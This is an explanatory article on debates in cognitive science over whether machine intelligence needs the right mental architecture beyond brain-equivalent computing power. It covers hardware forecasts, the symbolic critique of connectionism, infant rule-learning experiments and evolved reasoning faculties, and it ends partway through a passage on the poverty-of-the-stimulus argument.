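# Cognitive scientists' arguments that intelligence needs the right mental architecture, not just computing power

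## The dispute over brain-equivalent computing power

Cognitive science studies the mind as an information-processing system, drawing on psychology, linguistics, philosophy and computer science. Between the 1980s and about 2012, several of its best-known figures argued that matching the speed of a human brain would not by itself make a computer intelligent. They included the psychologists Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and Douglas Hofstadter, who writes computer models of thought. Though they disagreed about much else, each held that a mind needs the right cognitive architecture. This is the fixed organisation of a mind or program, consisting of its kinds of representation (internal states that stand for things), its memories, and the operations that act on them.

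Cognitive scientists made some of these arguments in reply to engineers who forecast the date of machine intelligence from the falling price of computing. They made others in reply to psychologists who offered neural networks, systems that learn from examples, as models of the human mind. It matters which group an argument was meant to answer, because one that works against the engineers may not work against the psychologists.

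### The forecasters' arithmetic

The two forecasters who drew the most attention were Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and electronic keyboards. Both estimated how many operations (elementary calculations) a brain performs per second, then asked when a computer that fast would become affordable.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers. His evidence came from robotics, his own field. In 1979 a robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross thirty metres of a cluttered room. Researchers' computers stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) through the 1980s, and robots still performed poorly. By the middle of the 1990s expensive workstations had reached 100 MIPS, and robots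 began to drive long distances at speed.

For the brain itself, Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, because biologists know roughly what it computes. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each signalling edges or movement in one patch of the image, and it gets through about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Hence:

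1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

The multiplication assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. More importantly, it assumes efficient software. The figure of 100 instructions describes an existing, efficient program, but nobody had written the corresponding program for the tissue that understands a sentence or plans a journey. The figure of 10^14 is therefore the speed a brain-like machine would need if it ran excellent software that did not yet exist.

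In *When will computer hardware*, Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He put the speed of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. That may be true, but nobody had measured that fraction independently, so the check is weak.

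Kurzweil's estimate was higher, at about 10^16. Estimates of this size come from counting connections between nerve cells. In the special report *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), the science writer John Horgan multiplied a quadrillion (10^15) connections by about ten pulses a second to get 10^16 operations per second. John Koza, who invented genetic programming (breeding programs by variation and selection), arrived at 10^15 from fewer connections working faster. Moravec explained the difference between his estimate and Kurzweil's in a talk preserved in organism.earth's *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. He said that counting at the level of neurons gives a larger number, and that he preferred to replace a few hundred neurons at a time with the most efficient code for the same job.

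The dates came from Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The usual estimate was that computing power doubled every eighteen months. High-end desktop machines had reached 1,000 MIPS by the time Moravec wrote *Rise of the Robots*. Reaching 100 million MIPS would require a 100,000-fold increase, or about seventeen doublings, which would take about twenty-five years. That fits his prediction that cheap machines would have sufficient hardware in the 2020s.

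Kurzweil assumed a faster curve. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days and would do so again in 25 years, which means doubling every ten months. He saw Moore's law as only the latest stretch of a trend that began with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 American census. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted, he wrote that silicon would reach its limit around 2020 and some other technology would take over. According to notes by Craig Kaplan in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the power of all human brains combined by 2050. If computation per dollar doubles every ten months, that forecast implies that $1,000 would buy the power of a single brain by about 2023.

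This kind of forecasting can tolerate a hundredfold disagreement about the brain's computing power. A factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings, so it moves the date by six to ten years. The neurobiologist Steven Rose objected in the 2008 report that much of the brain's computation may go on above and below the level of the neuron, which would make its power many orders of magnitude greater. Even a factor of a thousand would add only fifteen years at the slower rate of one doubling every 18 months.

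The forecasters' hardware predictions were fairly accurate. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations per second in 2011. Consumer graphics cards of the early 2020s perform on the order of 10^14, about what Moravec had expected, though these operations are not quite equivalent to the instructions he counted. The $1,000 computer with the power of a brain that Kurzweil predicted did not arrive on time. Critics of the forecasters' conclusion therefore needed to object to something other than the numbers.

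### Holland, Hofstadter and Pinker reply

On 1 April 2000, Hofstadter gave such objections a public forum by bringing Kurzweil, Moravec and six others to Stanford University for a symposium titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". In the announcement, which Engelbart forwarded to a mailing list (*Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, 2000), the organisers insisted that Kurzweil's and Moravec's recent books were "not the works of crackpots", but called their scenarios surrealistic and often shocking.

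John Holland gave the sharpest reply that afternoon. Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, a method that improves candidate solutions by variation and selection, said, "Progress in software has not followed Moore's law," according to an attendee's report in Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*. The exact wording comes from that attendee, but Kaplan's notes also have Holland saying that the effectiveness of software was nowhere near doubling every eighteen months.

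Holland's example was the board game Go, which has vastly more possible positions than chess. The number of positions grows exponentially with the size of the board, so on a larger board a program that relies on checking positions loses whatever it had gained from faster chips. Going from a 19-by-19 board to a 20-by-20 board adds 39 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, and so multiplies the possible arrangements by 3^39, or about 4 × 10^18. A program that had to examine every arrangement would need its speed to double about 62 times to make up for the extra row and column. At eighteen months per doubling, this would take more than ninety years.

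In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, using trained neural networks to pick out the few moves worth examining. Holland was right that enumerating moves faster would not be enough. If he meant Go as a guide to timing, he was too pessimistic about how soon somebody would find a method that worked.

He also argued that predictions thirty years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them, and he saw no such theory of intelligence. He did expect intelligent machines eventually, but not by 2100. Nobody on the panel denied that such machines were possible, and Hofstadter admitted that he had not included any serious naysayers.

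Hofstadter doubted the forecasts partly because of their timing and partly because of what they implied about people. In an interview excerpted in *Hofstadter on AI*, he said he was glad that AI had a very long way to go, and that Kurzweil's apparent optimism struck him as "a deeply pessimistic view of the nature of the human mind". If a few decades of chip-making could reproduce the mind, there would be less to the mind than he believed. That is a reason to hope the forecasts are wrong, but a reason to think so also requires an account of what the forecasters left out, which Hofstadter had in his theory of analogy-making.

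In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked a number of scientists and technologists about the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines cleverer than people begin to design still cleverer machines, faster and faster. Hofstadter doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries, and Gordon Moore was also sceptical. Pinker, asked when it would come, replied "Never, ever". In his comment, which Zorpette and Horgan include, he wrote that "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." He also argued that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it will happen, giving as examples the domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars people imagined when he was a child.

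Pinker's comparison with jet-packs is weak, because Kurzweil and Moravec were extrapolating from a measured trend, not just imagining a future. His main objection is that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. He gave no argument for this in that short entry, but his theory of how the mind is organised supplies one. He was not saying that machines cannot think. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, praised Thomas Hobbes's idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation and held that physical processes can explain the brain's cognitive feats.

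Kurzweil and Moravec also probably did not believe that computing power alone would produce intelligence. Kurzweil proposed to get the software by scanning the brain and copying how it works. Moravec expected decades of commercial robot-building, starting with a vacuum cleaner about as intelligent as a guppy and progressing through machines comparable to a lizard and then a mouse. He expected the first rivals to human intelligence in about 2050, a quarter of a century after the hardware would be cheap. Both men thought that the rate of progress depended on hardware and that effort and commercial incentive would supply the rest. Holland, Hofstadter and Pinker thought that the main limit was ignorance about the mind, which faster chips do not reduce at any predictable rate.

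### Three claims that come apart

"Computing power is not enough" can mean at least three things:

1. Computing power is not sufficient for intelligence.
2. Some particular structure is necessary as well.
3. Evolution, or an engineer, must build that structure in, because learning cannot supply it.

Almost everyone accepts that computing power alone is not enough for intelligence. A supercomputer running an empty loop performs a huge number of operations and does nothing intelligent. In 2000, Holland went only a little further. He said that a theory was missing, but he did not say what structure the theory would require or where a machine might get that structure.

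Hofstadter also accepted the second claim. He thought intelligence depends on a particular organisation of flexible, overlapping concepts, and that a program without it would be rigid however fast it ran. But he thought people build up most of their concepts over a lifetime, so he did not have to accept the third claim. Similarly, a fluent reader needs mental machinery for recognising letters and words, but nobody is born with it.

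Pinker, Fodor and Marcus are the main proponents of the third claim, in quite different versions. Pinker argues that natural selection equipped the mind with specialised faculties. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, also denied in the 2008 report that brain size was enough, but he thought the missing ingredient was "experience and training". His company Numenta was developing a memory system modelled on the human neocortex. He and Pinker could agree that Moravec's multiplication did not yield a mind while disagreeing about nearly everything someone trying to build one would want to know.

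### Neural networks and language models

Marcus came to the hardware question late. His well-known attack on Kurzweil, a review of *How to Create a Mind* in The New Yorker, dates from 2012. His earlier book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), like the critique that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published in 1988, disputed connectionism, the view that neural networks that learn can explain cognition without explicit symbols and rules.

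A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 1, 0 and 1 over connections with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives 1.3. It then applies a simple rule, such as passing on the total only if it is above zero. Units usually form layers, each feeding the next. Horgan's calculation for the brain treats a connection between nerve cells in much the same way, counting one small operation each time a signal arrives.

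Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network receives an example, such as a photograph of a cat, and produces an answer. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and the training program shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions over enough examples, the network usually gives good answers, including for photographs that were not in the training set.

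A large language model is a very large network of this kind, trained first to predict the next piece of a text. The training program splits the text into words and parts of words, gives the model a stretch of it, and compares the model's prediction with what came next, so the text itself supplies the right answers. Further training usually follows, for instance on example conversations or on problems with checkable solutions.

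Most such models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer processes each position in a text using information from other positions, which in a language model are the earlier ones. Components called attention heads determine which positions to use and what to copy from them. Given "Anna lent Ben her bicycle, and the next day Ben thanked", a head at the last word may copy "Anna" as the likely next word.

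A transformer with random weights performs as many operations per second as the same transformer after training, but it produces gibberish. So the first claim holds for language models as clearly as it does for the supercomputer running an empty loop. The third claim is harder to settle by looking at a language model. Training set the weights, but engineers chose the layout of layers and attention heads before training, and a defender of built-in structure can fairly ask how much the model's abilities depend on that layout.

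## The argument that thought needs symbols and variables

By the late 1980s many psychologists hoped that neural networks would replace the older view of the mind as a system for manipulating symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the networks then in fashion lacked a kind of structure that thinking requires. Running such a network faster would not supply it. Their argument leaves open whether people are born with that structure or learn it.

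Despite the paper's combative tone, the two sides agreed on several points. Connectionists accepted that minds contain representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that neurons carry out thought and that a symbol system could perform many operations at once. They disagreed about whether a mental representation has other representations as its parts.

A symbol machine of the kind they described can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold". It writes expressions on a tape and follows one rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. P and Q are variables that any expression can fill. The shorter sentence is part of the longer one, so the machine only has to copy that part. It can do this even with expressions that have never been on the tape before.

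In the network they compared with this machine, one unit stands for "it is raining and it is cold" and excites another unit that stands for "it is raining". The network makes the same inference, but through a connection that serves only this pair of units. "It is snowing and it is dark" would need another pair and another connection. This is easy to miss in diagrams of networks, because the designer labels the units with sentences, which have parts. The units have no such parts, and the network would run the same way without the labels. Spreading each representation over a hundred units makes no difference unless some portion of the pattern itself represents rain.

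### Productivity and systematicity

The case that thought needs such parts runs roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is productive, meaning that there is no fixed limit to the number of different thoughts a person could in principle have. It is also systematic: whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A system that builds its representations from reusable parts, and whose operations depend on how those parts fit together, has both properties because of the way it works.
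3. A network of associations between units without such parts need not have either property.
4. So the mind, at the level of its representations, is not a network of that sort.

The argument from productivity goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. It holds that people can think an unlimited number of thoughts, which a finite brain cannot store one by one and so must assemble. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the psychologists who led the revival of neural networks, doubted that this ability is unlimited, because people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which has only two clauses packed inside another. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this sentence overloads memory, and that people easily follow a nursery rhyme that adds each new clause at the end, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". Still, people only ever have a finite number of thoughts,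 and a connectionist can refuse to assume that they could have unlimited ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore based their case on systematicity, which does not require that assumption.

A traveller who memorises a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. One explanation is that they know a pattern (noun phrase, verb, noun phrase) and know that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. Anyone who knows this can produce and understand "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John" and even "John loves John". The explanation also requires compositionality, because "loves" has to contribute the same meaning to each sentence. Idioms lack this property, so knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

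*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an inference to the best explanation and uses a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans to show how it could be tested. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned 100 separate sentence meanings, while another learned twenty word meanings and a way of combining them. Nobody could tell the speakers apart on those 100 sentences. But if both learn an eleventh name from a single new sentence, the speaker who knows the parts will immediately understand the nine other sentences that use it.

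The claim that symbols guarantee systematicity is the step most open to doubt. A programmer could write a grammar in which "John" may only come before the verb. This system would have symbols, parts and rules, yet it could represent John loving the girl but not the girl loving John. So symbols produce systematicity only with sufficiently general rules. A connectionist may equally add an assumption about how networks come to organise themselves. The symbolic explanation may well need the more natural addition, which would count in its favour, but much less than a guarantee would.

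Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that animal thought is systematic too. If it weren't, they said, some animals should be able to learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger. They admitted that this was an empirical question, but said they would bet that such animals are rare.

### The implementation dilemma

The obvious reply is that some network might be systematic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this. Rumelhart and McClelland had themselves pointed out that simple units can make up the components of an ordinary computer, and a network wired that way could run any symbol system that fits in its memory. But Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the symbol system would then be what explains the thinking. *Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma in terms of the "language of thought", Fodor's name for the mind's symbol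 system. The connectionists' theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, but if it does so by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one.

The argument depends heavily on the word "implementing." Transistors implement a spreadsheet, but someone who wants to know why the spreadsheet changed a total needs to hear about cells and formulas. A description of the transistors would not answer the question, and the same spreadsheet would run on a different chip. If networks implement thought in the same way, psychologists should go on studying symbols and leave networks to people who study the brain's wiring.

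This was a serious problem for psychologists who had promised to do without symbols and rules, but it is hardly one for engineers. If training a large network produces a working symbol system inside it, engineers have the machine they wanted, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about the structure it needed. Anyone who cites their argument to show that neural networks cannot lead to machine intelligence also needs a reason to think that training will not produce such a system.

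Some connectionists denied that they had to choose. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the dilemma depends on networks lacking structured representations, when connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build them. A method from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky is a good example, and Marcus, in *Relations between Variables*, works through it with small numbers. Suppose the pattern 110 stands for John and the pattern 011 stands for the role of agent, the one who does the loving. Multiplying each digit of John's pattern by the whole agent pattern gives a grid of nine units:

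| | agent: 0 | agent: 1 | agent: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **John: 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **John: 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **John: 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grid is a case of variable binding because it temporarily assigns the value John to the placeholder "agent". The same multiplication can assign the girl's pattern to that role, so the method treats John and the girl alike. But the grid does not contain the pattern 110 the way a written sentence contains the word "John". Whether the method amounts to a symbol system depends on how literally one takes the word "part", and Fodor and Pylyshyn took it very literally. Marcus points out that the grid only records a binding, and that a network would need further machinery to use it.

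### Copying a four-digit number

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued mainly from what networks lack by design, while Marcus wanted to know what networks fail to learn, which researchers can test by training them. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) defended three ingredients of symbol manipulation: relations between variables, structured representations, and records of individuals as distinct from kinds (a neighbour's dog rather than dogs in general). He was criticizing networks that have very little innate structure and learn by backpropagation, and he complained in the preface that audiences kept taking him for an opponent of all connectionism.

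A relation between variables holds for any value, as y = x + 2 does. Marcus concentrated on relations that give a different output for every input, because nobody can get a new case right by remembering an old answer. English speakers can add "-ing" to a verb they have never met, such as his own invention "outgorbachev". (The past tense is a more contested example.) The simplest relation of this kind is identity, in which the output is the same as the input:

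| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

Marcus trained a network to copy binary numbers, using one input unit and one output unit for each digit. All the training numbers were even, so they ended in 0. When given 1111, the network generally answered 1110, while the people Marcus asked answered 1111. The training examples fit both "copy everything" and "copy three digits and then write 0", so the network's answer was logically consistent with them, but its inductive bias differed from people's.

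The cause is the rule that adjusts the weights, and it is easiest to see in a network with four inputs, four outputs and nothing in between. Each output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. After each example, every weight changes by this amount:

learning rate × (target output − actual output) × input

Suppose every weight starts at 0.1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the network is given the input 1010. Two inputs are on, so each of the four outputs is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The first output should have been 1, so its error is 0.8, and its weights from the two active inputs each rise by 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. The last output should have been 0, so its error is −0.2, and its weights from the active inputs each fall by 0.1, to zero. The weights from the last input don't change, because that input is 0 and 0.5 × error × 0 = 0.

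The last input is 0 in every even number, so those weights never change, however long training lasts. After enough passes through the eight even numbers from 0000 to 1110, the outputs for the first three digits each have a weight of 1 from their own input and 0 from the other two. The output for the last digit has a weight of 0 from all three. Every weight from the last input is still 0.1. Now present 1111:

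- The outputs for the first three digits are each 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.
- The output for the last digit is 0 + 0.1 = 0.1.

Rounding to whole digits gives 1110.

Marcus's own networks had hidden units between the inputs and outputs, but these don't correct the last digit. Backpropagation multiplies the change in each weight by the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input was always 0 in training, so the weights from it to the hidden units stay where they started, however fast the computer is. The weights into each output change according to that output's own error. Training the first three outputs also changes the hidden units, which might make them more useful to the last output. But the last output still has to learn how to use them from its own errors, and its target was always 0. Marcus calls this training independence.

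Marcus also tested whether a network would do better if the last digit's input unit had been on during training. He added an input that told the network whether to copy a number or invert it, turning every 1 into 0 and every 0 into 1. He trained it to invert all sixteen numbers, which often turned on the last digit's unit, and then to copy the even ones. It still failed to copy 1111. He found the same problem with words in a network designed by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, which learned to predict the next word of a sentence. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", the network could not complete "a blicket is a".

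Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, describes the scope of this failure in terms of a training space, which contains every input made up entirely of feature values that occurred in training. The number 0110 can lie inside that space even if it was not a training example, as long as each of its digits occurred in the same position in some training example. The number 1111 lies outside because at least one of its positions never held a 1 in training. Marcus argues that networks of this class can generalise inside the space but cannot extend a relation such as identity beyond it.

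Whether an input counts as outside the training space depends on the encoding. If the activity of a single input unit represents the whole number, and one weight connects it to a single output unit, training on 2, 4 and 6 moves that weight to 1, and an input of 15 then gives 15. Marcus makes this point himself, and says that such a network implements a relation between variables. An engineer could also keep the four digits separate but make the connections from each input digit to the matching output digit share one weight, and all the other connections share another. Whatever the network learned about the first digit would then apply to the last.

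So the derivation establishes a limit only for networks that combine a certain encoding with separate weights for each digit and a local learning rule. It does not predict how a transformer will answer, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. Marcus could fairly reply that weight sharing is built-in structure, since an engineer chose it before training began, but it is much less structure than a language of thought.

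People do not always generalise as freely as they do with the digits. Marcus cites an experiment by Zoubin Ghahramani and colleagues in which people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. People adjusted their aim mostly near those locations. A network with training independence may be the better model for skills like that.

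### Syllable patterns and seven-month-old infants

A short experiment on infants became one of the best-known pieces of evidence in this dispute because infants, unlike an adult who answers 1111, have not had years of practice with numbers. In *Rule learning by seven-month-old infants*, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) played infants synthesised three-syllable "sentences" for about two minutes. Some heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na".

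The test sentences used only new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed beside the loudspeaker while a sentence repeated, and an observer recorded how long the infant looked towards the light. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so longer looking at the unfamiliar pattern would show they had noticed the difference.

| Experiment | Patterns | Mean looking time, familiar pattern | Mean looking time, unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern |
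|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, new sounds | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

Because the test syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on how often one syllable had followed another. But in the first experiment, they might have learned a sequence of sound features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate at the start of each syllable, and recognised that sequence in the new syllables. Marcus and colleagues chose sounds for the second experiment that made this impossible. They also ran simulations with Elman's type of network, which could not distinguish the patterns.

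The infants might have distinguished ABB from ABA without learning a rule. Only ABB contains a doubled syllable, so they might have registered how often doubling occurred. Marcus and colleagues addressed this possibility in their third experiment by comparing AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled syllable. Infants could still have told those patterns apart by listening only to the last two syllables. Marcus later cited pilot data in which infants distinguished AAB from BAB, which both end in AB.

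His other, deeper answer is that to notice that any syllable has been doubled, a system must store one syllable and compare the next with it. That is already an operation on a variable, which most network models of the time did not include. This is a good reply to the view that infants only track which syllables go together. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the mind, because a detector for "same again" could be a specialised perceptual device that cannot handle other rules. *Artificial grammar learning by infants* defends a perceptual interpretation like this and reports a successful network simulation. If there is such a device, it is not confined to speech, because Saffran, Pollak and colleagues (2006), in *Dog is a dog is a dog*, found that seven-month-olds generalise the same patterns in pictures of dogs and cats.

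The original finding is also less secure than its fame suggests. Geambașu, van Renswoude and colleagues set out to replicate it closely in *Rule learning in infants in the speech and general auditory domains*. Geambașu and colleagues found no difference in looking time between familiar and unfamiliar patterns in a later replication with 96 infants at four laboratories. The argument about networks does not depend on the infants, since adults can complete "a blicket is a". But without a reliable effect at seven months, we have less reason to think that people have this ability before they have had much chance to learn it.

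Even a reliable effect would not show that the ability is innate, because infants of that age have been hearing speech and seeing things recur for seven months. A fair comparison would give the network some relevant experience too. In *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, Weyde and Kopparti (2018) found that several standard networks performed at or near chance on such patterns. They also describe earlier attempts to train a network on repetition beforehand. One team reported perfect accuracy on four test items, but another could not reproduce the result.

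## The argument that the mind is a set of evolved faculties

Marcus and his colleagues tested infants for a single mental ability, noticing a repeated syllable. Evolutionary psychologists believed that people are born to develop many specialised mental systems, which evolved by natural selection. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued this in detail in the 1980s and 1990s, and Pinker popularised the argument.

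Pinker begins *How the Mind Works* (1997) by asking why fiction has so many robots and real life has none. He answers that putting away the dishes involves several hard engineering problems, which people overlook because their brains solve them without effort. He compares the mind to the Apollo spacecraft, in which each system overcomes its own obstacle. He rejects the idea that any single cause, such as a large brain, explains human psychology. Interconnected's *portions of the mind* (2003) reproduces some of the faculties he proposed in *The Blank Slate* (2002). They include an intuitive biology, which assumes that living things have a hidden essence, and an intuitive psychology, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires.

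### Why a general-purpose learner would fail

Vervet monkeys climb a tree to escape a leopard, but an eagle sends them into the bushes, and a snake makes them stand up and search the grass. They have a different alarm call for each predator, because a single call would leave the listeners not knowing what to do. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, used this example to argue that specialised systems usually outperform general ones. They also made the stronger claim that a mind with nothing but general-purpose mechanisms could not have evolved at all, for three reasons:

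1. Learning by trial and error requires a definition of error, which differs between areas of life. Having sex with a sibling is an error in evolutionary terms, while helping a sibling often is not.
2. Some of the facts that matter are invisible within one lifetime, such as the effects of inbreeding over generations.
3. The number of possible actions and inferences grows exponentially, so a system with no prior guidance about what is relevant would never finish considering them.

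The second reason is clearest in the case of helping relatives. According to the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when C < rB, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative (both measured in reproduction), and r is their degree of relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose a woman can help her brother at a cost of 3 units to herself and a benefit of 4 to him. Since 3 is more than half of 4, selection favours refusing. But her mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours a mother who urges her daughter to help whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The brother gains by urging her even more often. The woman cannot observe when selection favours helping, and her family would teach her to help too often.

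The third reason is the most relevant to computing power, and it extends Holland's point about Go to everyday life. Someone with twenty options at each step has 400 possible two-step plans and 3.2 million five-step plans, so a faster chip lets a planner look only slightly further ahead.

The first two reasons are weak as arguments about machines, because a robot does not need to leave descendants. Even for people, they are better arguments for innate goals than for innate ways of thinking. One learning procedure could discover both what is good to eat and who would make a good partner, if hunger and attraction gave it different signals of success. Engineers provide a signal like this whenever they train a network.

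The third reason does apply to machines, but it rules out only a system that has to evaluate every alternative. A learner with a suitable inductive bias can ignore most alternatives without having a separate faculty for each subject. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, used one learning procedure for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and trained a network for each game to pick out promising moves.

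Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) argued in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* that if intelligence consisted of general methods of inference, computers running those methods at vastly higher speeds should have become intelligent, and they had not. They thought human intelligence was more powerful because it combines a few general tools with a large collection of evolved "expert systems". This was a reasonable reading of the record in 2010, but the methods they had in mind were formal ones such as logic and Bayes' rule (a formula for revising probabilities based on evidence). The failure of programs that lack knowledge about the world is evidence that such knowledge is necessary, but not that a machine can't learn it.

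### The selection task and the detection of cheaters

The best-known experimental evidence for an evolved reasoning faculty comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is "If there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other." People have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

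The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with some other number would break the rule. Most people choose D alone or D and 3. People do much better when the rule concerns what somebody may or must do. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments and found these rates, as shares of the four standard patterns of answer:

| Kind of rule | Example | Correct choice |
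|---|---|---|
| Abstract | If there is a D, there is a 3 | 19% |
| Everyday | If someone goes to Boston, he takes the subway | 29% |
| Permission or duty | If someone drinks beer, she must be over 19 | 64% |

*The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) proposed that people have a specialised system for reasoning about exchanges. Cosmides argued that cooperation between unrelated individuals can evolve only if they can detect cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its requirement. To rule out familiarity as the explanation for correct answers, she wrote stories about invented cultures with strange rules. One rule was that any man eating cassava root must have a tattooed face. In one story, cassava root was a prized aphrodisiac reserved for married men, who had tattoos. In another, it was simply the food that grew where married men lived. *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange*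 (Cosmides and Tooby, 1992) reported that about 75% of people answered correctly when the rule described an exchange, compared with the usual rate of under 25% for unfamiliar descriptive rules.

Cosmides reversed the rule to test whether talk of exchange just helps people think logically. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that if Ben gives Ann $20, she gives him her watch. Logically, the agreement is broken only if Ben pays and gets no watch. But someone checking whether Ben cheated will look for a case in which he took the watch without paying. With reversed rules of this sort, people chose the cards that could expose a cheat, although this was logically wrong, about as often as they had chosen the correct cards with the unreversed rules.

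Critics then suggested that people reason well about permissions of every kind. In 2010, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby gave three groups of 25 students rules from an imaginary tribe. When the rule was that anyone going out at night must tie a red rock around the ankle, 80% answered correctly. The figure fell to 52% for a rule about staying home and 44% for one about taking out the garbage. Only going out is a benefit to students, so only that rule resembles an exchange. The drop counts against the theory that people reason equally well about all permissions. Still, the two lower figures are well above the 5–30% that Cosmides and colleagues give for descriptive rules, so something besides detecting cheats probably helped.

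The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the psychologists Cara and Girotto offered a different explanation in *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (1995). They argued that people work out what the speaker means, as they do in any conversation, and choose the cards that seem relevant to that meaning, with hardly any reasoning about the cards themselves. If so, a suitable story should produce correct answers even if it doesn't involve cheating.

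Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, describe a story in which a prince boasts that in his country, "if a person is of working age, then this person has a job". A listener immediately thinks of the unemployed, who would prove him wrong, and 70% of participants chose the right cards. When the prince said instead that people over 65 have no job, only 25% did. Neither statement is a contract, and nobody in the story can cheat.

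Cosmides, Tooby and their colleague Laurence Fiddick replied that a specialised system should override general comprehension whenever both apply. That may be true, but it makes the selection task a poor test of whether the specialised system exists, since comprehension could produce the same answers. Sperber and Girotto accepted that the mind has evolved faculties and regarded comprehension as one, but they argued that nobody had yet properly tested the proposed cheater detector.

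Defenders also point out that three- and four-year-olds can detect cheats and that the pattern appears among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Western schooling is therefore unlikely to explain the ability. But children everywhere take turns, share food and complain when somebody breaks a bargain, so they have plenty of opportunity to learn it.

### What children could not have learned

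To show that something is innate, one has to show that experience could not have supplied it. Chomsky argued this for grammar, in what linguists call the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. His standard example is the way English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?", and a child who hears many such pairs might settle on either of two rules:

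- Move the first "is" to the front.
- Move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

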